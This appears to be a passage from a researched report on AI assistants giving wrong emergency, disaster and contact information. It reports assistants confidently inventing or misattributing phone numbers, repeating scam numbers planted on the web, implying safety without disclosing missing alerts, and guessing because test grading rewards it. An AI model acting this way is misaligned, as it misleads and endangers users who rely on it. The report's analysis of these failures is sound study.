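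Fadurudeen also told the model to say that it couldn't see live alerts and to point users to official sources. He classed only 12 of the 69 answers as disclosing this, and 31 still implied calm, which is no clear improvement on 26. The study has serious limits. Fadurudeen built the system, graded every answer alone and revised the grading categories after seeing the first results. The test used only one model and included no alerts from the most severe class. Still, the difference between 26 cases and none is large, and the only change was whether the model received the alerts.

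Assistants can make the same kind of substitution when a question doesn't name a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as those for unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, their answers in English more often stayed general or compared countries.

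A worker in Ireland could thus get a correct account of American unemployment insurance that never says which country it describes. The percentages probably overstate how often this happens in conversation, because the prompts were bare phrases and real users often give more clues.

### Place names and disaster damage

A model's general knowledge can influence its answer even when the user supplies local evidence. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models satellite and other overhead images from 43 disasters and asked whether the images showed damaged buildings. For each disaster, some images showed an area beforehand, with every building intact, and others showed it afterward, with visible damage.

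The researchers kept the image and the question the same and changed only one sentence, which named a place but never mentioned a disaster. Averaged over all the models, the results were:

| Place named before the question | Reported damage in images of intact buildings | Reported damage in images of damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% |
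| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming the disaster's location made the models more likely to report damage, whether or not there was any. In the researchers' example, a model correctly finds no damage in a picture of Beirut's port taken before the 2020 explosion, but reports damage when the request names the port. Naming a place without a famous disaster made the models less likely to report damage, so they missed more of the real damage.

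The effect seems to come from what the models had learned about past disasters. It was stronger for disasters they had learned more about, and in the models with public weights, it disappeared for recent disasters they couldn't identify. When the researchers gave a place and date but no image, the models predicted damage in 80.3% of responses.

Telling the models to rely only on the image was not a good remedy. When the request included both place and date, this instruction cut the rise in false alarms from 14.5 percentage points to 3.3, but it also reduced the detection of real damage by 21.3 points.

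The study used images, not text questions such as "Is my street flooded?", and it simulated rescue decisions without a human analyst. An assistant that has no current report from a town might similarly rely on the town's history, which would put residents of places with no famous disasters at a disadvantage. This suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it holds for the questions residents ask.

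### The Mount Shasta rescue

At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers got lost on Mount Shasta in northern California after planning their climb with Google's Gemini. They left camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reached the summit at 7 p.m., according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). The ascent took 16 hours instead of the eight they had planned. The sheriff's office recommends that climbers turn back if they haven't reached the summit by noon.

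The hikers came down in the dark, strayed into Mud Creek Canyon and spent the night there, one of them with an injured knee. Rescuers reached them on Monday morning. The sheriff's office blamed their reliance on Gemini. It said Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, especially once the climb stretched beyond one day.

Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was less critical of the advice. "It wasn't terrible information," he said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). He added that the hikers had also made bad decisions.

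Both views could be right, because a packing list that is adequate for eight hours can be dangerously short for a night on the mountain. In FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, the Forest Service recommended a fixed turnaround time, paper maps and enough food and water for "a long day or two". Gemini's plan contained serious omissions if it had no turnaround time and no allowance for delay, but if it gave the noon limit and the hikers ignored it, they were responsible for that part of the failure. Nobody seems to have published the conversation, so it's unclear which details Gemini left out.

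Two other visitors to Mount Shasta that year had wrong information from AI, rather than incomplete information. One pitched a tent near a "No Camping" sign because ChatGPT had said camping there was allowed, and the other carried an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a mountain.

There is no sign yet that such advice has increased the number of rescues. Peterson (2026) reports in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* that Meyers' office averages about a dozen rescues a year and was on track for an average 2026. Meanwhile, the share of visitors to Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming who said they used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year.

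## Wrong phone numbers and other contact details

An answer that leaves out a condition may still be partly useful, but a caller who dials a phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger or nobody. The number can be wrong for four reasons, which the user can't tell apart by looking at the answer.

| Kind of false number | How it arises | What the caller may find | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
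| Made up | The model writes plausible digits that come from no source | A stranger or a dead line | A web search for the number, which finds nothing linking it to the office |
| Real, but for the wrong body or country | The assistant attaches a working number to the wrong name | Someone who answers for another organisation | A web search for the number, which finds its real owner |
| No longer in use | The assistant learned or retrieved an old page | A dead line, or whoever has the number now | The office's current contact page |
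| Planted | Someone put it on the web so that assistants would repeat it | A person who answers in the company's name | The company's own website, app or bill |

Searching the web for an old or planted number can mislead, because several pages may seem to confirm it. Asking the assistant is no more reliable. Willison (2024) describes a man who asked Meta's chatbot whether a number was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot said it was legitimate, but the number belonged to a scammer. Only a number the office itself supplies, such as one on a recent bill, is a good check in all four cases.

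### Numbers that reach strangers

It can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred, even with a screenshot. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *El extraño caso del hombre* that a Spanish engineer named Fernando received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. One person wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another asked about a laser treatment, and others were looking for a used mountain bike or a car wash. The pharmacy's customer sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Most of the other cases Fernando could trace also came from Gemini Flash, and one came from ChatGPT.

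Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* gives two experts' explanations. AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thought the number might have appeared on commercial web pages before Fernando got it in 2021. José Hernández-Orallo, of the University of Cambridge and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested the models had made it up. Models don't produce digits perfectly at random, so the same combination can come up repeatedly. Google also called the error a possible hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model generates.

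Neither explanation is fully convincing. A single previous owner is unlikely to have run a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. But two companies' models are unlikely to invent the same nine digits independently, which suggests they learned the number from a common source. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, though a page that once listed it may have disappeared.

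A model may also get only part of a number right. In June 2025, Meta's assistant in WhatsApp gave a private individual's number as the helpline of the British train operator TransPennine Express. *To avoid admitting ignorance* reports Meta's reply that the number was on the man's business website and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. British numbers usually have 11 digits, so a model that gets the first five right and guesses the rest could produce any of a million numbers, many of which may belong to someone. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classifies the case as an incident because of the harm to the number's owner, but the error also meant that the assistant had not given the traveller the helpline number.

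Sometimes any number an assistant gives is wrong because the contact doesn't exist. Gemini gave out the mobile number of Daniel Abraham, a software engineer, as the WhatsApp contact for a service called PayBox, and he received messages from its customers. PayBox doesn't offer customer service through WhatsApp, according to apd.cat's *Requests to delete AI data grow 400%*, so the correct answer was that there was no such contact. Abraham submitted a formal deletion request, but said the messages kept coming every day.

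AI assistants can also give correct contact details for an organization that can't help. Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, describes a flood of emails begging for help from 404 Media, a news site that doesn't provide technical support. A reader who checked the site's address would find it correct, and would notice the error only by checking what 404 Media does.

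Outdated numbers are easier to explain. When a Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT for their own phone number, it gave one they had used for many years but no longer had. The number seems to have come from a PDF of a public-records request. ChatGPT warned that it couldn't verify whether the number was still active.

### The police line in Salem, Oregon

According to AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, people who searched Google for the non-emergency police line in Salem one June, apparently in 2025, got a private individual's number as the top result. He was the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, and he received voicemails meant for the police, including reports of someone driving erratically on the highway.

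Mitchell inferred that Google's AI had made up the number, because it did not appear anywhere else on the internet. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The number could also have come from a mistaken entry in a business directory or map that an ordinary search doesn't show. The reply that AARP quotes from Google doesn't mention the Salem number. Google described the accuracy of AI Overviews as "on par with other well-established search features". It said that some oddities were inevitable with billions of searches a day and that it used such errors to improve its systems.

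The callers left messages, so the voicemail greeting evidently didn't alert them to the mistake. Someone who leaves a message there about a dangerous driver may believe the police have the report and not call again.

### Why arbitrary facts are hard to learn

A model can infer an area code from a town's name, but the remaining digits follow no pattern, so it has to have seen them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study such arbitrary facts mathematically, using birthdays as their main example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

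Kalai and colleagues begin their proof with recognising true statements, which is easier than writing them. Suppose a model sees a list of phone numbers for offices it has never encountered, half of them correct and half random. It can't reliably tell which are correct. The proof shows that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on this kind of test, minus some correction terms. If the model can only guess on the test, it will get nearly all such numbers wrong when it has to write them.

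To estimate how often questions concern facts missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. The idea, which goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, is that if many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others.

Suppose the training data contains ten sentences that each give a utility's phone number:

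- Six give the number of a large electricity company.
- Two give the number of a county gas supplier.
- One gives the number of a village water board.
- One gives the number of another village's water board.

Two of the ten mentions are of numbers that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The rate is a share of mentions, so it is 20% even though the water boards are half of the four utilities. If users ask about utilities in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions should concern utilities that the text doesn't cover.

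The full result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The term d measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data. It is usually small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text.

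Ten sentences are far too few for the formula to be useful, so suppose there are a million, still with a singleton rate of 20%. If the area code is known, seven digits remain, so W is almost 10 million and 2/W is negligible. The third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or about 0.12. If d is zero, the error rate must be at least 0.20 − 0.12, or 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some model with d = 0 could have an error rate of about 21% or less in this example.

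The lower bound depends heavily on the size of the training sample. With 10,000 sentences, the third term is about 0.9, so the bound is below zero and uninformative. With a billion, the term is almost zero and the bound is close to 20%. Kalai and colleagues' simpler summary, that a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once, is therefore a good approximation only for very large samples.

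A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know". But training text that discusses a utility's phone number usually gives the number, so such a model would imitate the text badly and d would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. They point out that a system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would not hallucinate. Utility phone numbers are well suited to such a database.

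The formula can't give an error rate for ChatGPT or Gemini. Nobody seems to have measured the singleton rate for utility numbers, and people in an emergency don't ask about utilities in the proportions found in training text. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but web pages contain old and mistyped numbers, so a base model's actual error rate could be higher.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

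Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues also argue that models still guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of giving the right number for a water board, it scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Models trained to do well on such tests learn to guess.

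Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the same 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − (0.7 × 9) = −6, so the model does better by abstaining. They choose the penalty to make grading clear and consistent, and they acknowledge that it won't match the harm a wrong answer would do to each user.

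The argument that this incentive exists is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing the incentive causes. To measure that, developers would have to train similar models under different grading rules and compare their errors. Developers also share responsibility with test designers, because they decide which test scores to pursue. Still, the argument fits the results of the CitizenQuery benchmark, in which models almost never declined to answer questions about British government services.

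Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis treats all errors as equally serious and doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't said. A request for "the emergency number" that doesn't name a country is one such question.

A single web page with the water board's number may be too little for a model to learn from in training, but it is enough for an assistant that finds the page while answering. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but add that the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing convincing. A search can also return an old or planted number, which the assistant may then repeat.

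### Planted customer-service numbers

Several people reported planted numbers in Google's AI summaries in 2025. Alex Rivlin, a business owner, searched for Royal Caribbean's customer-service number to book a cruise shuttle. The person who answered knew the cruise line's prices and terminology, and persuaded Rivlin to share credit card details. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* quotes Rivlin as having spotted the fraud "just in time", but Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) reports that the scammers made unauthorised purchases.

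In another case, a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, searched for its customer-care number after an order went missing. The person who answered asked the customer to share their screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so any phone number would have been false.

Android Authority describes similar complaints about Southwest and British Airways. The user who reported the false British Airways number found three months later that the result had been fixed. Google told The Washington Post that it knew about the problem, had taken action against some of the numbers and was working to improve results. Threevector reports that Google was also strengthening protections for AI Overviews and trying to prioritize official numbers where possible.

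Aurascape, a company that sells AI security products, found planted phone numbers in answers from Perplexity, an AI search service, and Google's AI Overviews. One was a false reservations number for the airline Emirates. According to Gizmodo, the assistants had retrieved the numbers from the web, and the models had not been corrupted. Retraining the models would therefore not have removed the numbers.

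Gizmodo could not reproduce the error. Perplexity declined to give a number for Emirates, warned that many of those online were unreliable, and sent the reporter to the airline's website. It did the same when the reporter pressed it for a number. This was a good answer because the airline's website was a reliable place to look, but one test can't show how often Perplexity responds this way.

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that researchers detected active scam campaigns aimed at 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. The figure counts every brand targeted, whether or not an assistant gave a false number for it. The researchers also found that copies of planted pages could remain available to AI systems after the originals were removed.

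They reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that pays people to report security flaws, though it had already acted against some false numbers in 2025. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary. This variation makes the problem harder to investigate, but a false number that appears in only one answer out of twenty can still reach many people.

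Marcia Hannon's experience shows why a false number can be convincing. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that Hannon needed to change Swiss International Air Lines flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The number on their tickets was disconnected, and the airline's online chat had 47 people ahead of her. After more than an hour, she called a number that Google displayed, and someone answered immediately. The supposed agent emailed her a form with the Swiss logo. After she signed it, a company unrelated to the airline charged her card $4,500, but American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it.

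Hannon had first tried an official number, but it was out of date. A utility could similarly push customers towards a false number if it leaves a dead one on its bills or can't answer its real line during a storm. The planted numbers in these reports were for commercial companies, not emergency offices, so it is unclear how often people looking for emergency help encounter them.

### Tests of crisis helplines

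Independent researchers have tested crisis helpline numbers more directly than other contact details. In a 2025 study, Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues sent 29 chatbots messages from a simulated user at risk of suicide and checked, among other things, whether they supplied the right emergency number. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, according to Scienceline. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the wrong numbers were for the United States.

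More chatbots gave the correct local number when the prompt named the country, but Pichowicz told Science in Poland that only slightly more than half did. A chatbot that doesn't know the user's country may assume the one most common in its training data. A wrong number is more serious when the country was named, because the chatbot had the information it needed.

The American numbers were real, so a web search would have confirmed that they belonged to crisis services. A user in Poland would also have needed to check which country they served. A developer could prevent much of this error by giving the chatbot a short table of numbers by country and having it ask for the user's country when it doesn't know.

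A helpline number can also be out of date. PsyPost reports that in a study by RAND, a US research organisation, ChatGPT consistently gave an older hotline number instead of 988, the current number of the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. A caller may not notice such an error if the old number still forwards calls, but otherwise will reach nobody.

*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models offered any specific resource, such as a helpline, to users who disclosed a mental health crisis. DeepSeek scored highest at 0.83 out of 1, with Claude and Gemini close behind. ChatGPT and Llama scored much lower, and Grok 3 offered no specific resource in any response examined. The test measured omissions, so a model could score well while giving wrong numbers.

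These results may not apply to models released since then. The design of the 2025 tests is still useful for new ones because it separately checks whether the assistant offers a number, whether the number is current, and whether it serves the user's country.

### Business numbers, web addresses and shelters

No one seems to have independently measured how often assistants give wrong numbers for utilities, police or emergency offices. The available figures for phone numbers come from a marketing agency, Seer Interactive, and cover commercial brands. Its *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes 178 prompts put to seven models. Accuracy ranged from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini.

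Those figures imply error rates between 11% and 32%, so the average cannot be 36% unless the headline figure measures something else. The agency's finding that 59% of the sources cited were third-party sites may be more useful, since numbers on those sites can be old or planted. A citation to such a site shows where the assistant found the number, but not that the company still uses it.

AI assistants can also give people unsafe web addresses. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity shopping questions about roughly 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper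 against it.

These were real websites, not addresses that a model had invented. Questions about smaller brands and regional websites were more likely to produce risky answers. People looking for a small local utility might have the same problem, since an assistant has fewer genuine pages to find, but Podqi tested only shopping.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the shelter addresses that assistants give during emergencies. Such a test would need to record when each shelter opened, closed or filled up, because an assistant can give the correct address of a building that is no longer taking people in.

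## When an assistant should answer, express doubt or refer the user

The address of a shelter is useful only if the shelter is still taking people in. An assistant that has the address but no current information about space can give the address alone, add that the shelter may be full, or send the user to the county office that runs it. The right choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. It also depends on how people read the wording, because a warning they misread or ignore does not protect them.

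### Calibration and wording

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence are correct. Researchers can measure that confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They average these gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about deadlines. It has 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

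A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Finding wrong answers requires discrimination, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

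Users normally see only the wording, which may sound more or less certain than the model's internal confidence warrants. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula for how well the two match, which researchers call faithful calibration:

score = 1 − the average, over all sentences, of |how certain the sentence sounds − the model's confidence in it|

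Suppose an assistant gives a two-sentence reply about Mill Lane. "The utility estimates noon on Thursday" sounds 90% certain, which matches the model's 90% confidence. "The outage line is 555-0142" sounds 100% certain, but the model's confidence in the number is only 30%. The gaps of 0 and 0.7 average 0.35, so the score is 0.65. Changing the second sentence to "It may be 555-0142, but I'm not sure" would bring the score close to 1 without making the number any more likely to be right.

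Yona and colleagues write that models usually sound sure even when their internal confidence is low. They blame training text that contains few expressions of doubt, and later training that makes models more overconfident. Grading that rewards guessing probably adds to the problem. Yona and colleagues also cite studies in which reasoning models, which work through a question in steps before answering, expressed their confidence better. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no such benefit from reasoning training alone, across seven models and five datasets. Its three methods of estimating internal confidence gave different results for the same reasoning, so some of the disagreement between studies may come from how researchers measure confidence.

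An assistant can give an outdated answer even when its wording perfectly matches its confidence. If it has fetched only the 8 a.m. notice for Mill Lane, it will probably give the same confident answer, "10 p.m.", every time anyone asks, although the utility has since replaced that estimate. Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. For emergency information, a simpler partial remedy is to state when the estimate was issued. A resident who reads at 6 p.m. that an estimate dates from 8 a.m. can see that it is ten hours old.

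### How people read confident, hedged and longer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can judge from an explanation alone if a model's answer is right. The 301 participants each saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was correct.

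In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing (0.5). The wording of the explanations therefore did not convey most of the useful information in the models' internal confidence.

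In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write answers of three lengths, saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The other 179 participants rightly trusted the hedged answers less. They also trusted longer answers more, but the extra length did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on that task was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of about nine words.

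Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two agreed. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew the subjects well enough to correct the model. A resident who doubts a restoration time, by contrast, can check the utility's notice.

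Hedging can also affect what people do. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a study with 210 participants, used a puzzle in which one player places pieces on another's instructions. Participants read the player's messages and decided whether to accept each move. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports these results:

| Message or view | Wrong moves that participants accepted |
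|---|---|
| Generic message | 78.3% |
| Description of the move | 57.1% |
| Hedged message | 36.4% |
| The board itself | 30.1% |
| Hedge triggered by the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% |

Participants who read hedged messages were also better at telling right moves from wrong ones than those who read generic messages, so the hedges did more than make participants reject everything. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty worked less well, though only 42 people tested them.

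But hedged answers can still be persuasive. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most, and highly confident ones led to fewer reversals. People also went against the AI's position surprisingly often. Many had misread it, and misreading was more common when the AI expressed low confidence. In an emergency, someone could easily take a sentence such as "I can't be certain the order has not been lifted" to mean the opposite.

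More detailed displays of uncertainty can discourage people from checking an AI's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard factual health questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other groups saw it for either the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

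People who saw uncertainty for each step opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% among those who saw none. They also searched the web less, on 24.7% of questions compared with 34.2%. Word-by-word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people who saw uncertainty for each step felt able to judge the answer without leaving the page. One plain sentence about what to check may therefore be safer than a detailed display.

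Experience with an unreliable assistant doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the early conversations, helpful AI advisers always argued for the right answer and unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful advisers 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, unhelpful advisers persuaded them 48% of the time and helpful ones 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

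Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. People discover some errors in emergency information later than others. A dead phone number is obvious as soon as someone dials it, but a person who misses an aid deadline may not find out for weeks.

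### When an unchecked answer is acceptable

A simple rule compares the cost of checking with the expected cost of an error. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and C the cost of checking, including the time it takes. Acting without checking costs p × L on average. Checking costs C, and nothing more if the check always exposes an error. An unchecked answer is therefore acceptable only if

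p × L < C, or p < C ÷ L

If a check costs $5 of someone's time and an error would cost $5,000, skipping the check is justified only if the chance of error is below 5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1%. The Alaskan storm survivors received an average of about $17,000 in FEMA aid, so if an error would lose someone that amount, the chance would have to be below about 0.03%.

Assistants are far from that level on many questions. In ISD's test, 12% of the English answers to voters were outdated or inaccurate. At that rate, a $5 check is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about $42. Even a perfect test score may not be enough evidence. States United found no errors in 402 responses, but an assistant with a true error rate of 0.7% would get that result about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent answers with no errors.

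If a check catches only a share q of errors, the limit becomes C ÷ (q × L). A check that catches half of all errors is less useful, so the limit in the first example doubles to 0.2%.

The direction of an error matters even more. Suppose a needless evacuation costs a family $300, and staying in a dangerous area costs the equivalent of $1 million. If checking the answer costs $5, the family could accept without checking a 1.7% chance that "the order is still in effect" is wrong, but only a 0.0005% chance that "the order has been lifted" is wrong. An assistant therefore needs much stronger evidence to report that an alert is over than to report that one is in force. If a fire is close, checking may take too long, and it is safer to leave first.

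An assistant usually can't know how much a user could lose. Missing the same deadline may matter little to a renter with no damage but cost a neighbour thousands of dollars. However, the assistant can make checking easier by linking to the exact official page, which makes it worthwhile for more people to check.

It could also simply abstain more often, but that would withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. If the 5% is a share of the answers given, then out of 100 questions:

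- The model answers about 38, of which 36 are right and 2 are wrong.
- It declines about 62, including 39 that it would have answered correctly.

A model discards fewer of its correct answers when it is better at telling them from wrong ones. At an AUC of 0.85 it discards about 28% of them, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published AUCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, but these are for models without web search. If an assistant can look up the answer, doing so is better than abstaining. Models rarely abstain in practice, as the CitizenQuery benchmark showed.

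### The argument for referring users and nothing more

Some people may reasonably want assistants to stay out of emergencies altogether and only say where to look. The argument has three premises:

1. The issuing body's information is more current than the assistant's.
2. The user can reach the issuing body.
3. Referral costs the user little.

It concludes that in an emergency the assistant should refer the user and not attempt an answer.

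The first premise is usually true. States United adds that no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for accurate voting information, though it acknowledges that state websites vary in quality and can be wrong. But an agency may have newer information than its web page shows, as PG&E did for several hours during the San Francisco blackout.

A utility's official estimate of when service will return can be current and still wrong, and a user who checks it directly will find the same mistaken time that an assistant would quote. If the official page is the best source, that is a good reason to use its information, but an assistant with retrieval can often read the page for the user.

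The second premise is weakest when people most need help. The website of Hawaii's emergency agency appeared to be down about two hours after the Kamchatka earthquake. In a power cut, a household may lose its internet and depend on a weak phone signal. A short text reply needs much less data than an interactive outage map. But the assistant also needs a connection, and if the official site is down, the assistant may have only an old copy of it.

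A Spanish speaker who follows a link to an official notice may find it only in English. An assistant could help by translating it, but this carries risks because the models in ISD's test did worse in Spanish than in English. Translating a notice the assistant has just fetched is probably safer than composing an answer in Spanish from many sources, though ISD did not test this.

The more specific a referral is, the less time and risk it adds for the user. A link to the right notice may take a few seconds to follow, while "Contact your local authorities" sends the user on a search that may turn up an outdated or fraudulent phone number. Referrals can also burden other people. If thousands of residents call the utility for a restoration time it has already published, someone reporting a live wire may have to wait.

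Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that an assistant should include a referral. The argument also needs a fourth premise, that giving an answer as well would do more harm than good. Some evidence supports this premise, because people tend to accept an answer once they have it. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues agreed with the model in 82% of responses. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw no uncertainty information opened none of the links beside the answer on about 44% of questions.

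The fourth premise is most convincing for the status of an evacuation order or a tsunami warning. A false all-clear can be fatal, so an assistant without a live official feed should refer the user rather than guess. For a restoration time, a dated answer with a link is usually better than a link alone, because the user can plan with the answer and use the link to check it.

### Google's change from summaries to links

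On or around 2 February 2026, during States United's second round of testing, Google began replacing its AI summaries for many election questions with lists of links. This let the researchers compare the two formats for the same kinds of question.

| Measure | Written summaries | Links only |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 224.5 words | 9 words |
| Average number of links | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Answers that mentioned the state election site | 55.6% | 0% |

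The fall to zero makes the change look worse than it was. The lists the researchers collected without signing in still had an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, about one in six. But no text recommended an official site, so a voter had to pick it out from nearly ten results.

A list with no written answer avoids misstating a deadline but doesn't tell voters that there is one. States United did not follow voters, so nobody knows whether more or fewer of them reached the official site after the change.

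Google applied the change unevenly. Summaries reappeared on several days in February, and the researchers' spot checks suggested that they still appeared for questions on other subjects. When the researchers asked Google's AI for the reason, its answer listed accuracy, fewer hallucinations, publishers' concerns and making search more profitable. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model has no special access to its developer's decisions.

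The researchers recommend that platforms always link directly to the relevant state election site. They also suggest a permanent referral outside the generated text, such as the banner that directs Claude users to TurboVote, a non-partisan voter information service. Such a banner stays in place even if the answer is wrong or the company changes the format. During a disaster, a similar banner could link to official alerts, as long as they were for the right county.

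### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's Government Digital Service tried to make answers more reliable by building GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK and links to the pages it used. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks.

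Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The assessment, which involved subject experts and automated tools, counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published government content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers addressed only part of the user's question, so the failure rate includes omissions as well as false statements.

The Government Digital Service credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better AI models, so the figures don't show how much the restriction to official guidance helped. The restriction does make answers easier to check, because each one should be based on a GOV.UK page.

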